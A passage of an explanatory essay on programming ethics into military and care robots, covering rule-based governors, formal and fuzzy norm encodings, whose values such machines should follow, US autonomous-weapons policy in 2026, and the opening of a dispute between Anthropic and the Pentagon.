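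The project did not put the governor on an armed robot, give it real sensor data or compare its decisions with those of soldiers. It shows that a program can apply such rules to a scene that someone has already described correctly, but it does not test Arkin's larger claim that robots could behave better than soldiers. Arkin described these first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision" in his 2007 report, quoted in Schneier (2008), *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*.

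### Proving that a harm is only a side effect

The governor counts expected deaths but does not distinguish intended deaths from side effects. Many people think this distinction matters. A pilot who bombs an arms depot knowing that a night watchman may die seems to act differently from one who bombs the watchman's house to frighten the other guards, even if one person dies in each case. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to the Middle Ages, expresses this difference.

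Selmer Bringsjord, one of the leaders of the 2014 project, had long favoured robots that perform only those actions which they can prove to be permissible, in a logic that humans have chosen. In 2017 he and his colleague Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu applied this idea to double effect in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*. They turned the doctrine into conditions that an action must meet:

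- the action is not forbidden in itself
- its good effects outweigh its bad effects by more than a set amount
- the agent intends a good effect and none of the bad ones
- the bad effects are not the means by which the good ones come about

They wrote these conditions in a formal logic that has operators for obligation, belief and intention and can represent events over time. An automated theorem prover, a program that searches for a chain of valid steps from premises to a conclusion, then checks the conditions one by one. They tried it on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone intervenes. Diverting the trolley onto a side track where it will kill one person passes, because that death does nothing to save the others. Pushing a person in front of the trolley fails, because the person's body is what stops it.

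Before the prover can check an action, people must tell it which actions are forbidden, what each action will cause and when, a number for how good or bad each effect is, how far the good must outweigh the bad, and what the agent intends. For the arms depot, they would have to state that the bomb destroys the weapons, that it may kill the watchman, and that his death contributes nothing to destroying them. The proof is fairly easy given those premises, but it provides no evidence that they are true.

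Intention is the most awkward premise. It is a state of mind in a person, but here it is a statement of the machine's goals, which its designers or planning software supply. If an engineer enters "destroy the depot" as the goal and leaves out frightening the guards, the strike on the house may look like an attack with a side effect. The logic is also so expressive that no program can settle every question in a finite time, so a prover that finds no proof within its time limit has not shown that none exists.

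### Rules with "unless"

More recent work outside the military uses a form of rule that is closer to ordinary speech. Townsend and colleagues devised what they called SLEEC rules, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Each has the form "when this happens then do that, unless something else is true, in which case do another thing". A rule for the robot in the collapsed apartment block might be:

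when you hear a voice then approach it, unless the route crosses a loose slab, in which case stop and call the engineers

The governor can only block an action or choose a less harmful version of it. A SLEEC rule can also require the robot to act, which suits rescue and medical work, where doing nothing is often the worst choice.

In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) describe software they built to enforce such rules while a robot is running. One part turns sensor readings into conditions, such as "the user is not exercising". A second evaluates the rules and produces the required actions, and a third translates those actions into tasks that override whatever the robot had planned. Engineers can replace the rules without rebuilding the robot.

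The test case was a robot that helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre, with nine rules about privacy, exercise, food and sleep. Four academic experts on such rules reviewed them, and the team changed some as a result. In 750 tests with randomly chosen conditions, the software produced the expected action every time. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average and at most 104, with under 2 milliseconds spent evaluating the rules. It would therefore be fast enough for a checkpoint where a soldier has about three seconds to decide.

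The perfect score came from simulated conditions, so the robot did not have to work out whether anyone was exercising. The expected answers came from the rules themselves, so the tests show that the software follows its rules but do not test whether the rules are good.

One of the nine shows the difference. When a patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute, unless the patient did too few repetitions. In that case it offers encouragement, unless it has already done so. Then it asks how the patient is, unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case it stops the session and calls a nurse. In the team's encoding, each "unless" applies only if all the earlier ones do too. If a patient finished every repetition but hurt a knee on the last one, the robot would therefore show the next exercise instead of calling a nurse.

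De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would not call a nurse for someone who only lacked motivation, and they say other software should deal with severe physical problems. This division is reasonable if the other software exists. But most people who read the rule in English would probably expect an injured patient to get a nurse in every case. Unlike a soldier, who can guess what an officer meant by a badly worded order, the software follows the rule as encoded, and a test that compares the software with its own rules cannot reveal that the rule differs from what readers expect.

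### Matters of degree

Some conditions are hard to judge as simply true or false. In one example, a patient asks a care robot to open the curtains. The robot should do so unless she is undressed, but if she is "highly distressed", it should open them even then. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes handling such terms with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth between 0 and 1.

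The patient gives each kind of clothing a score for how dressed it makes her, and sets a threshold, say 0.8. A dress scores 1 and is enough by itself. One sock at 0.12 and a hat at 0.11 add up to 0.23, so the robot treats her as undressed. For distress, the software gives her age, blood pressure, temperature and heart rate each a degree of "low", "medium" or "high", then applies further rules to combine these into an overall degree. A final step turns that degree into a decision, since the curtains must either open or stay shut.

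They also replace "unless" with a chain of "if, then, else", because logicians disagree about what "unless" means. The curtain rule becomes "if she is dressed, open the curtains; else if she is not highly distressed, leave them shut; else open them". The designer also has to rewrite the conditions, because a mechanical translation would begin "if she asks, open the curtains", and the robot would open them without checking whether she was dressed.

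Assadi and Inverardi illustrate the method with a case study and write that nobody had yet fully implemented and validated a fuzzy system for ethical decisions. The method's main advantage is that it makes borderline cases visible. A robot that treats a heart rate of 179 as calm and 181 as distress is too crude, and a gradual scale avoids that jump. However, the scale measures heart rate, which may also be high in a patient who has just finished her exercises and isn't upset.

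The word that matters most in war is "excessive", the test in the legal rule on proportionality. With fuzzy logic, engineers could give each planned attack a degree of excessiveness and block anything above 0.8. But no one can say how many villagers' deaths would be excessive for destroying a bridge with the same authority that a patient has to say how dressed she feels in a nightgown. Fuzzy logic would let an army record its judgement more finely than Arkin's five levels do, but the army would still have to make that judgement itself.

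### Where the checks fail

All of these methods start from a description of the scene, and any error in it carries into the decision. If the drone's map did not show the cemetery, the statement about a cultural landmark would be missing, so the governor would not apply the prohibition and would move on to the drone's orders, which were to attack. Arkin and colleagues wrote that accurate target identification was beyond the state of the art in most situations, but assumed it for their research. Computer vision has improved a great deal since then, but it is still hard to determine from camera images whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer guarding his goats.

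Arkin replies that robots will eventually perceive a battlefield better than people do, because they can have more kinds of sensor, process data faster and combine views from many places. He adds that a robot has no life to lose, so it can move closer for a better view when its assessment is uncertain. The second point is stronger because it holds even with imperfect sensors, as long as the robot can detect its own uncertainty. If it assigned high confidence to a wrong assessment, it would not move closer to check.

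Rules can also conflict, and the governor then lets a single prohibition outweigh any number of obligations. This gives a clear answer and makes sense when holding fire is the safe choice, as it often is. Holding fire is less safe if the people in the cemetery are about to fire a mortar at a school. De Sanctis and colleagues look for conflicts before the robot starts work by listing actions that must never occur together, such as opening and closing the same door. This catches only the conflicts that somebody has thought to list. The robot medic's choice between the injured Marine and the field hospital would be harder to catch, because stopping for the Marine and delivering the medicine are both good actions that conflict only when time is short.

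When no rule covers a case, the governor does not let the robot fire, because it permits firing only when a rule obliges the robot to fire. The SLEEC software treats such a case as ethically acceptable, on the assumption that the set of rules is complete. De Sanctis and colleagues recognise that an incomplete set can leave the robot in an unacceptable state with no way back, and they propose revising the rules as problems appear. A rehabilitation centre can do this fairly safely with nurses nearby, but in a war, civilians may be killed before anyone notices that a rule is missing.

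At a 2014 meeting of Army researchers that McNally reported on, Arkin said, "I don't know how to program a robot to be good," but that he did know how to build in constraints that would make it refuse. He gave the example of a weapon seconds from impact when a school bus comes into view and there is no time to call a human.

### A weapon that only refuses

Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott took this idea further in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* in 2018. They contrasted "maximally just" machines, which would work out both what they may attack and what they may not, with a "minimally just" weapon, which would refuse only clearly unlawful targets. It would look for protected symbols such as the red cross, protected places, basic signs of surrender, and possibly people too badly wounded to fight. If it found any of these, it would call off the attack. Humans would still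 choose the targets, and the software could go into weapons that armies already use.

This removes several of the difficulties, because the weapon only has to recognise a short list of things, many of them designed to be easy to recognise. It doesn't have to decide what counts as excessive harm or whether a man with a rifle is a fighter. Its mistakes are also less dangerous than those of a machine that picks targets. If it fails to detect a red cross, the result is the same as with an ordinary missile, and if it detects one that isn't there, the attacker loses a shot.

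An enemy could exploit this by painting red crosses on its ammunition trucks, or by using patterns that confuse image recognition. Scholz and Galliott consider both objections and conclude that armies should build such weapons anyway. Misusing the red cross is already illegal, and armies still respect it even though some enemies cheat. But if the software has blocked several attacks on falsely marked trucks, a commander would be tempted to switch it off.

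The greater limitation is that the software would protect few people. Most civilians in a war carry no emblem, are not surrendering and are not in a hospital. The software would spare an ambulance at a checkpoint, but it has no rule for a driver who speeds up and waves an arm out of the window.

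## Whose values: law, nations, publics and designers

Whether a robot learns norms or checks its plans against written rules, people have to choose them. Critics raised this issue as soon as the Navy announced the 2014 grant. Reason's *The Problem of Military Robot Ethics* called the moral calculus of war "too murky and too widely disputed to install in a machine". Its example was targeted killing by drone, which people disputed even though humans controlled the drones almost entirely.

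Scheutz's description of the project partly answers this question. According to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, he thought a morally competent robot would be able to learn, apply and discuss the laws and conventions "on which humans tend to agree". Malle and Scheutz added that their framework only listed the capacities that ordinary people expect of one another, and did not determine what "true" moral competence is. The team would therefore find out which norms people share and model those, without having to choose among moral theories.

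This is a reasonable way to start, because people agree on a great deal. Hardly anyone thinks a robot should drive over a wounded man to save ten seconds. But a military robot will face cases on which people disagree, and then its makers must follow somebody's view. They could turn to the law of war, the policy of the country that owns the machine, public opinion, or the people who live where it operates. Otherwise, the robot's behavior will reflect its engineers' own assumptions.

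### The law of war as a shared minimum

George Lucas, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, thinks the law is enough. In *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*, Lucas (2013) writes that "we neither want nor need our unmanned systems to be ethical". He says they need to be safe, reliable and programmed to conform to international law and the mission's rules of engagement. He complains that people use "ethics" to mean personal intuitions, good outcomes or legal compliance, and so end up arguing about different things. Engineers can turn a legal standard into a design specification and hold back the machine until it meets it.

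Lucas would judge the result by what he calls the Arkin test, Arkin's standard of doing at least as well as human soldiers. He also holds that a lawful and justified mission doesn't become wrong just because a commander replaces the pilot with software of proven reliability, unless the weapon or method is itself unlawful.

The best argument for this view is that states on opposite sides of wars have accepted the same rules. The most detailed treaty on distinction, proportionality and precautions, Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, had 175 parties in June 2025, according to Wikiwand's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed.

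Those six states still have duties under customary law, which comes from what states generally do and accept as law. A state doesn't have to agree formally to a customary rule, as Els Debuf of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in a statement that the Charity & Security Network quotes. The rule binds the state if the practice behind it is widespread, representative and virtually uniform. The ICRC's database lists over 160 such rules, including distinction and proportionality.

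But the law is only a minimum. It gives little help with the checkpoint robot's everyday choices. Even on the use of force, two states can accept the same rule and apply it differently.

### What the law leaves open

Suppose an engineer has to program an armed checkpoint robot to obey only the law of war. A man walks out of a field at dusk carrying what may be a rifle or a hoe over his shoulder.

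Additional Protocol I requires the parties to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. When the United Kingdom ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that this rule applies only when substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect the troops. Until 2023, the US Department of Defense held in its *Law of War Manual* that customary law contained no such presumption. Under the revised manual, commanders must presume that a person is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

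The engineer has to express "doubt" as a number, and no treaty gives the figure. If the robot may fire only when it estimates at least a 95 per cent chance that someone is a fighter, and its estimates are accurate, then up to 5 in every 100 people it fires on could be civilians. With a threshold of 70 per cent, up to 30 could be. The engineer must also choose whether the threshold falls when soldiers nearby are in danger. The British declaration seems to allow this, but the treaty itself does not mention it.

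Now suppose the robot recognises the man. A month ago a drone filmed him building roadside bombs in a shed, but today he is on his way home from his field. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under guidance that the ICRC published in 2009, an act counts as direct participation only if it causes the harm in a single step, so planting a bomb counts but building one in a workshop generally does not. A civilian regains protection after each act, unless he has a continuous combat role in an armed group. Under the broader US manual, assembling bombs close to the time or place of their use also counts, and someone who fights repeatedly does not regain protection in between.

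To program either position, the engineer would have to list the acts that count and say how long each one counts. The time limit matters more for a robot than for a soldier, because a private who comes on duty a month later won't recognise the man, but a network of robots with face recognition could still identify him years later.

The proportionality rule does not settle which advantages and harms count. Several parties to the Protocol, including Germany and the United Kingdom, have declared that "military advantage" means the advantage of an attack as a whole, not of its separate parts. If an army must destroy four bridges to stop an enemy column, and expects three civilian deaths at each, a program that assesses each bridge alone might find that destroying it achieves almost nothing, and reject all four strikes. A program that assesses the strikes together would weigh 12 deaths against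 stopping the column, and might approve them. Australia has also declared that the advantage includes the security of the attacking forces, so its engineers could count a soldier's life saved as a reason to accept more civilian harm, but they would still have to decide how much more. They would also have to decide whether civilian harm includes the death of a patient a week later because the strike cut off a hospital's electricity.

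The duty to take precautions is limited to what is "feasible", which depends on the equipment. Algeria's declaration, recorded in the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*), interprets the word in light of the circumstances and the information available. A soldier at dusk may have no feasible way to check whether someone is holding a hoe, but a robot that can send up a small drone does, and the engineer has to specify how many minutes it should spend looking.

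Human officers also face all these questions, but they settle them case by case, sometimes with advice from a military lawyer by phone, whereas an engineer would settle them in advance for every robot that runs the same software.

### One country's own policy

Someone with authority could make these choices for the engineer. Lin and colleagues assumed in 2008 that American robots would follow the American military's code. There is a good case for this, because the government answers to voters and courts, and its soldiers would work under the same code as the robots beside them. National policy can also supply the missing numbers. DARPA's later term "military operational values", which covers principles such as the commander's intent, fits this approach.

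A government can choose a rule that it expects its own public to dislike. In 2017 an official German commission on self-driving cars ruled out distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age. The commission's job was to recommend a rule and give its reasons, so it didn't have to find one that everyone agreed on.

However, the driver at the checkpoint abroad cannot vote in the country that owns the robot. National policy can also change while the law stays the same. The American revision of 2023 changed no treaty, but a robot programmed with the old position on doubt would have needed a new default. Policy may be in dispute at home, too. Americans disagreed about targeted killing, *Reason*'s example, so a programmer told to follow "American values" would not have known which side to take.

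### Public opinion and the Martens Clause

The law of war refers to what the public thinks is right. The Martens Clause first appeared in the Hague Convention of 1899 and is now part of Additional Protocol I and of customary law. Under the clause, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants in cases the treaties do not cover. An army therefore can't assume that a new weapon is lawful just because no treaty mentions it.

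Lawyers dispute how much further the clause goes. Some regard it as a binding test of whether a weapon is lawful, and others as a moral guideline, according to the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018). Either way, appeals to conscience have helped to bring about bans. The ICRC called chemical weapons "barbaric" in 1918, and appealed to the "conscience of humanity" in its campaign against blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995. Doctors, veterans, religious figures and victims played a large part in the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions.

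Opinion polls are a rougher guide to the public conscience, but opponents of autonomous weapons often cite them. The ICRC collected several, some of which also covered remote-controlled drones. In 2011 Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos found 81 per cent of respondents against autonomous weapons and 10 per cent in favour, while the figures for remote-controlled drones were 53 and 35 per cent. Those who objected wanted humans to stay responsible, doubted the technology, or thought that humans should always make life-or-death decisions.

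In 2015 the Open Roboethics Initiative surveyed 1,000 people from 49 countries. Of these, 67 per cent wanted to ban all types of autonomous weapon, and 85 per cent said nobody should use them for attack. When asked to imagine themselves as the target, 60 per cent said they would rather face a remote-controlled weapon than an autonomous one.

The largest of these polls, by Ipsos in 2017, covered 11,500 people in 25 countries. Overall, 56 per cent opposed autonomous weapons and 24 per cent supported them, but opinion varied a good deal from country to country:

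| Country | Opposed to autonomous weapons |
|---|---|
| Russia | 69% |
| Peru | 67% |
| Spain | 66% |
| Argentina | 66% |
| United States | 45% |
| China | 36% |
| India | 31% |

These figures are evidence that unease was widespread before 2018. They are much weaker evidence of a single public conscience, since opposition in Russia was more than twice as high as in India. The ICRC itself warns that public opinion is not necessarily the same as public conscience, and that respondents may have different ideas of what an autonomous weapon is.

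Respondents to such polls also say whether the weapons should exist, which doesn't help an engineer set a threshold. People may answer quite differently when asked how a weapon should act. In the drone experiments by Malle's team, most of the participants willing to judge a machine wanted it to launch the missile despite the danger to the child.

### The Moral Machine experiment

One group of researchers asked the public for something close to a programmer's rule, though for cars. On their website, the Moral Machine, visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. For example, the car might stay on course and kill three old people crossing against the light, or swerve and kill its three passengers, one of them a boy. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, made by over 2.3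 million people in ten languages.

Each session had 13 dilemmas. The software varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. Because it combined these factors at random, Awad and colleagues could estimate the effect of each one separately, as the difference between two probabilities. For age, this was the chance that visitors spared young characters minus the chance that they spared old ones.

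Visitors' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. When choosing between a young group and an old one, they spared the young about 75 per cent of the time and the old about 25 per cent, a difference of 0.49. They cared much less about whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, or whether the car had to swerve.

Personal characteristics had little effect on preferences. Among the 492,921 visitors who filled in a questionnaire, none of six characteristics, such as sex, income or religious belief, reversed any preference or shifted it by as much as 0.1.

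Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 participants, gave each a score for all nine preferences, and had a program group the countries with similar scores. Three clusters came out:

- a Western cluster, with North America and much of Europe
- an Eastern cluster, with countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia
- a Southern cluster, with Latin America, France and some territories with French influence

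The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets, and stronger preferences for women and physically fit people.

These comparisons use standardised scores, which measure how far a cluster lies from the average country relative to the usual spread between countries, not the gap in percentage points. A large difference on the chart therefore doesn't necessarily mean that one culture spares the old and another the young. Still, the differences correspond to other known differences between the countries. The more a country differed from the United States in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, the more its people's answers on the website tended to differ from Americans', with a correlation of 0.49. Participants in more unequal countries more strongly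 preferred to spare characters of high social status.

That last finding is a good reason not to turn such preferences into rules. Visitors as a whole favoured executives over homeless people, and few governments would want to write that into a machine. Awad and colleagues say that the public's preferences should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of policy. Their participants chose to visit the site and were not a representative sample, and every dilemma left no uncertainty about who the characters were or who would die. Awad and colleagues defend a more limited use of the results. A government that refuses to favour children, as the German commission recommended, should know that it will have to explain itself when a car kills one.

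This limited use seems right for military machines too. The case against going further is stronger in war than on the road, because much of the law of war protects people the public at home may hate, such as captured enemy soldiers. A majority vote would be a poor way to decide how a robot treats them.

### The child and the older adult

The clusters allow a test of Scheutz's answer about norms on which people tend to agree. In his 2014 interview with Brown University, Malle gave the example of a robot that hears two faint voices in earthquake rubble, a child's and an older adult's, and must decide which to follow.

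At first the answer seems to work. All three clusters come from a population of visitors with a strong overall preference for the young, so the robot should go to the child. But suppose that it can reach only one of them in time, and estimates a 40 per cent chance of saving the child and a 60 per cent chance of saving the older adult. If it counts both lives equally, it goes to the older adult. If it gives the child's life a weight of *w*, it goes to the child only when:

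0.4 × *w* > 0.6, which means *w* > 1.5

The robot goes to the child if the weight is 2, but to the older adult if it is 1.2, even though 1.2 also favours children. These numbers are invented, but two communities can agree to favour children and still want opposite decisions from the robot. Such disagreement is likely, because Awad and colleagues found weaker preferences for the young in cultures that stress the respect due to older people. Under the German commission's rule, *w* would be 1, and the robot would go to the older adult whatever the local public preferred.

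The 2014 team's approach therefore covers cases where people share a norm and give it similar weight. Where they don't, it can usefully measure the disagreement, but it can't determine whose weight the robot should use. The team later suggested that a robot should ask a human when its list of duties does not cover a goal. That would help here if the robot has a working radio link, and the human who answers would then be supplying the values.

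### The people around the machine

Malle also said that a robot should know the norms of the community it resides in. For the robot in the rubble, that community might well be the people of the town. In one respect they have the best claim to have their norms followed, because they will be hurt if the robot makes a mistake.

Eberechukwu Owuamanam (2026), who is training as a Jesuit priest and has done humanitarian work in Nigeria, writes that the power to build autonomous weapons is concentrated in a few countries, while the people most likely to face them can't build or deter them. Delegations from poorer countries have warned that armies will probably test such weapons on people in those countries. Owuamanam compares this with the colonial wars in Africa, where the Maxim gun, an early machine gun, produced massacres rather than cleaner battles.

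Owuamanam takes up a question Pope Leo XIV asked in his encyclical of May 2026 about whose values people mean to align artificial intelligence with. His answer draws on African traditions, such as Ubuntu and the Igbo principle of Igwebuike, in which people understand a person through their relationships with others. An unarmed evacuation robot designed on this view might keep an injured girl with her grandmother, whereas a program that handles each patient separately would send them to different hospitals.

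For weapons, though, Owuamanam wants states to ban autonomous systems that target people, rather than have engineers program African values into them, because he thinks killing requires a conscience. So the person who argues most directly for the affected population rejects giving machines moral rules for killing, and asking that population to help write the firing rules would not meet his objection.

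Following local norms raises problems even for unarmed machines. The people of a town may disagree, some may support the enemy, and some customs, such as giving men medical treatment before women, would be bad to copy. An army could reasonably ask residents how a robot should search a house, whom it may film and when it should keep out of a cemetery, while keeping the rules that protect life and medical care the same for everyone. This would give residents real influence over how the robot behaves, though the army would still decide which rules they could influence.

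### Engineers and training data

Few people argue that programmers should choose the values of an army's robots. But someone has to turn written rules into numbers, and engineers at least understand what changing a number does. If nobody tells them which values to use, their own assumptions go into the software by default, along with any patterns in the examples they train it on.

Elliot Winter, a law lecturer at Newcastle University, describes one such danger in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. In 2023 the State of Palestine warned a United Nations expert group that a system might associate all males of military age with being combatants. If analysts label the men in old drone footage as fighters and the women as civilians, a program trained on the footage will learn to treat being a man as evidence of being a fighter, even if no one intends it. The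 man at the checkpoint would then be closer to the firing threshold even before the robot had checked what he was carrying.

Winter concludes that a human should supervise the weapon throughout its operation and be able to intervene. This would help with obvious mistakes but less with a bias that the supervisor shares, and the supervisor may well come from the same army as the analysts who labelled the footage.

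Large language models learn from text written by many more people, and engineers can't easily tell whose values the models pick up. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that such models judged moral cases systematically differently depending on the language. They generally matched human judgments best in English, even when their answers in each language were compared with the judgments of people who spoke it. This suggests that a model may be worse at moral judgment in Chinese, not just that it takes on Chinese values. A checkpoint robot that used such a model could assess the same driver differently depending on whether it processed his words in his own language or in an English translation.

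People's moral judgments also vary with culture, but perhaps less than one might expect. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) asked people in 14 languages to read summaries of five stories and choose between two possible morals for each. Across more than 2,100 choices, cultural background had some influence, but less than whether the moral fitted the story. This gives modest support to Scheutz's hope of finding common ground, although choosing the moral of a story is very different from deciding whether to shoot.

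An army that wanted to use a language model could at least check whether the model's answers hide moral disagreement. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) uses a suitable method, comparing how much a model's moral judgments vary between countries with how much people's answers vary in international surveys. If people's answers differ widely and the model's barely change, the model's output reflects one view as if everyone held it. The check would not settle which view the army should adopt, and the company that supplies the model may have its own limits on military use.

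### Allied machines with different rules

Armies often fight alongside allies whose rules differ from theirs. In Afghanistan, the treaty banning anti-personnel mines bound British troops but not the American troops in the same coalition. Many coalition governments also imposed "caveats", national limits on what their troops could do or where they could go. Commanders handled these differences largely by knowing which contingent could take which job.

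With autonomous machines, the differences would be inside the software. Suppose one country's drone detects a man digging beside a road at night. Its software applies a broad reading of direct participation and marks him as hostile. Forty minutes later he walks up to a checkpoint where an ally has stationed a robot. The ally follows the narrower ICRC reading, under which the man, if he is a civilian, has regained his protection. If the drone sent only the word "hostile", the robot may fire on him under a rule the ally rejects.

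Engineers could avoid this by having the machines exchange observations instead of conclusions. The drone would report that a man dug at a certain spot for six minutes and when he left. It would also report what he put in the hole and the estimated probability that this identification was correct. The robot would then apply its own country's rules. Allies might resist this because detailed reports can reveal how good their sensors are. The robot's country would also have to decide what the robot may send back, since a state that knowingly helps another carry out an unlawful attack can share responsibility for it.

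A coalition could instead give every machine the strictest national rule on each point. This is simpler and would protect more civilians in most cases, but a country that sent three robots could then restrict an ally that sent 300. The strictest rule is also not always clear. If gunmen attack a bus queue near the checkpoint, a rule against firing protects bystanders from the robot's bullets, while a rule requiring the robot to defend civilians protects them from the gunmen.

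If each country keeps its own rules, a commander can send whichever machine is allowed to do the job. Coalitions already do this with human troops, and it is often sensible. But it could also let the commander get round one country's limits by always choosing another country's robot. For people in the town, the same drive to market would be safe one day and more dangerous the next, depending on which ally ran the checkpoint, and they couldn't tell from the car which country's rules the robot was following.

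## Who decides in practice: governments, suppliers and treaty talks

Armies have to settle these questions even without agreement on whose values are right. In the United States, senior officials at the Department of Defense decide which autonomous weapons go into service. In 2026 one of the department's AI suppliers insisted on limits of its own, and the dispute went to court. Meanwhile, diplomats in Geneva argued over whether to write common rules for all armies.

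### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. Its central rule is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Neither version of the directive defines "appropriate", as the Arms Control Association points out, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed chance to clear up old ambiguities. The directive also allows weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, so the phrase can't mean that a person must approve every shot. The judgment can come earlier, for example when a commander decides to put the robot at this checkpoint for one night, set to fire only on vehicles that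 ram the barrier.

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice. The first approval comes before formal development, from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also check that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, will break off the attack or ask an operator.

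For the review before the weapon goes into service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The officials look at test results from realistic conditions, including an enemy trying to defeat the weapon. They confirm that operators understand it and can switch it off, that someone will monitor it in use, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended. Lawyers review it at both stages for consistency with the law of war and other applicable law.

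The three officials would have to review the checkpoint robot if it chose its own targets, but not if a soldier chose each one, because the directive would then class it as semi-autonomous. The exemption for guarding a base covers supervised weapons that hit equipment, such as incoming missiles, but not weapons that fire on people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

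The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, including those that attack people. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision put no major new limits on developing them, and that its flowchart and working group would make the process easier to follow.

The directive requires weapons with AI to follow the department's five ethical principles, adopted in 2020, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. These principles are duties for the people who build and use the software, who must take care, reduce unintended bias, keep the system understandable, test it, and be able to switch it off. The directive does not require the machine itself to reason morally. An army could add Arkin's ethical governor to a weapon, but it could also pass the review without one.

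The directive differs from Arkin on one point. He wanted a system that could err only by holding fire. The department wants the risk of unintended attacks reduced to "acceptable levels" while the weapon remains effective, and it explicitly rejects minimizing that risk by never attacking.

The directive does not cover the rescue robot in the collapsed apartment block, or most of the machines that interested the Navy in 2014, because they are unarmed. It also applies only to the Department of Defense. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic notes that it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or law enforcement and border control.

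The 2023 text was apparently still in force in December 2026. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* in July for an update to the department's definitions, and there has been no public sign of a replacement since.

### The January 2026 memo

Policy around the directive changed more than the directive itself. On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy memo telling the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of AI that does not fully behave as people intend.

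Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. He wanted models free of any supplier's usage policy that might limit lawful military applications. He also wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release.

That pace would be hard to combine with the testing in Directive 3000.09 if the model were part of a weapon. The memo does not mention the directive, so both apply, but two of the memo's instructions could weaken the directive. One requires the department's AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo. The other creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not in a statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board seems able to waive it. Before the memo, only the deputy secretary could waive the directive's senior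 review. No waiver of this kind has become public, and the board cannot waive the law of war.

Defense One (2026) counted "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among the "blockers" that Hegseth wanted to eliminate. His own list differs slightly and includes data sharing, contracting, and testing and certification where they cause delays. He did not repeal the five ethical principles. Under the heading of responsible AI, he prohibited models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers. He did not explain how to distinguish such tuning from training a model to refuse an unlawful order, which also shapes its answers around a view of right and wrong.

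### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review on 14 October 2026 of how closely military AI projects follow the Pentagon's guidance. NPR described the review in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, published by KJZZ. The auditors surveyed 10 officials working on 10 weapons and other tools, out of more than 300 AI projects. Some of these tools identify targets automatically, and others process surveillance or help with tactical decisions.

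The standard was six "responsible AI" tenets that the department issued in a 2021 memo. Most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow them. But four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.

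Ten answers are too few to show how common these gaps are across 300 projects. Some of the 10 projects were at an early stage, and identifying a risk is partly a sign that a team is doing its job. The answers also don't show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets were not rules, though people at the department understood them to be important.

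The answers on monitoring are still worrying. If no one is watching the checkpoint robot, a threshold that an engineer set too low won't be corrected.

The division that handles education on these guidelines is also understaffed. The department authorised 10 posts for it in 2023 but had filled only three by February 2026, and the GAO thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. The GAO recommended that the department address the understaffing and define the oversight office's responsibilities and meeting schedule more clearly. The department agreed, but KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October.

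### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Anthropic is the American company that makes Claude, a large language model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts of the company's dispute with the Pentagon in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had used a national-security version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed Claude Gov to be used to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

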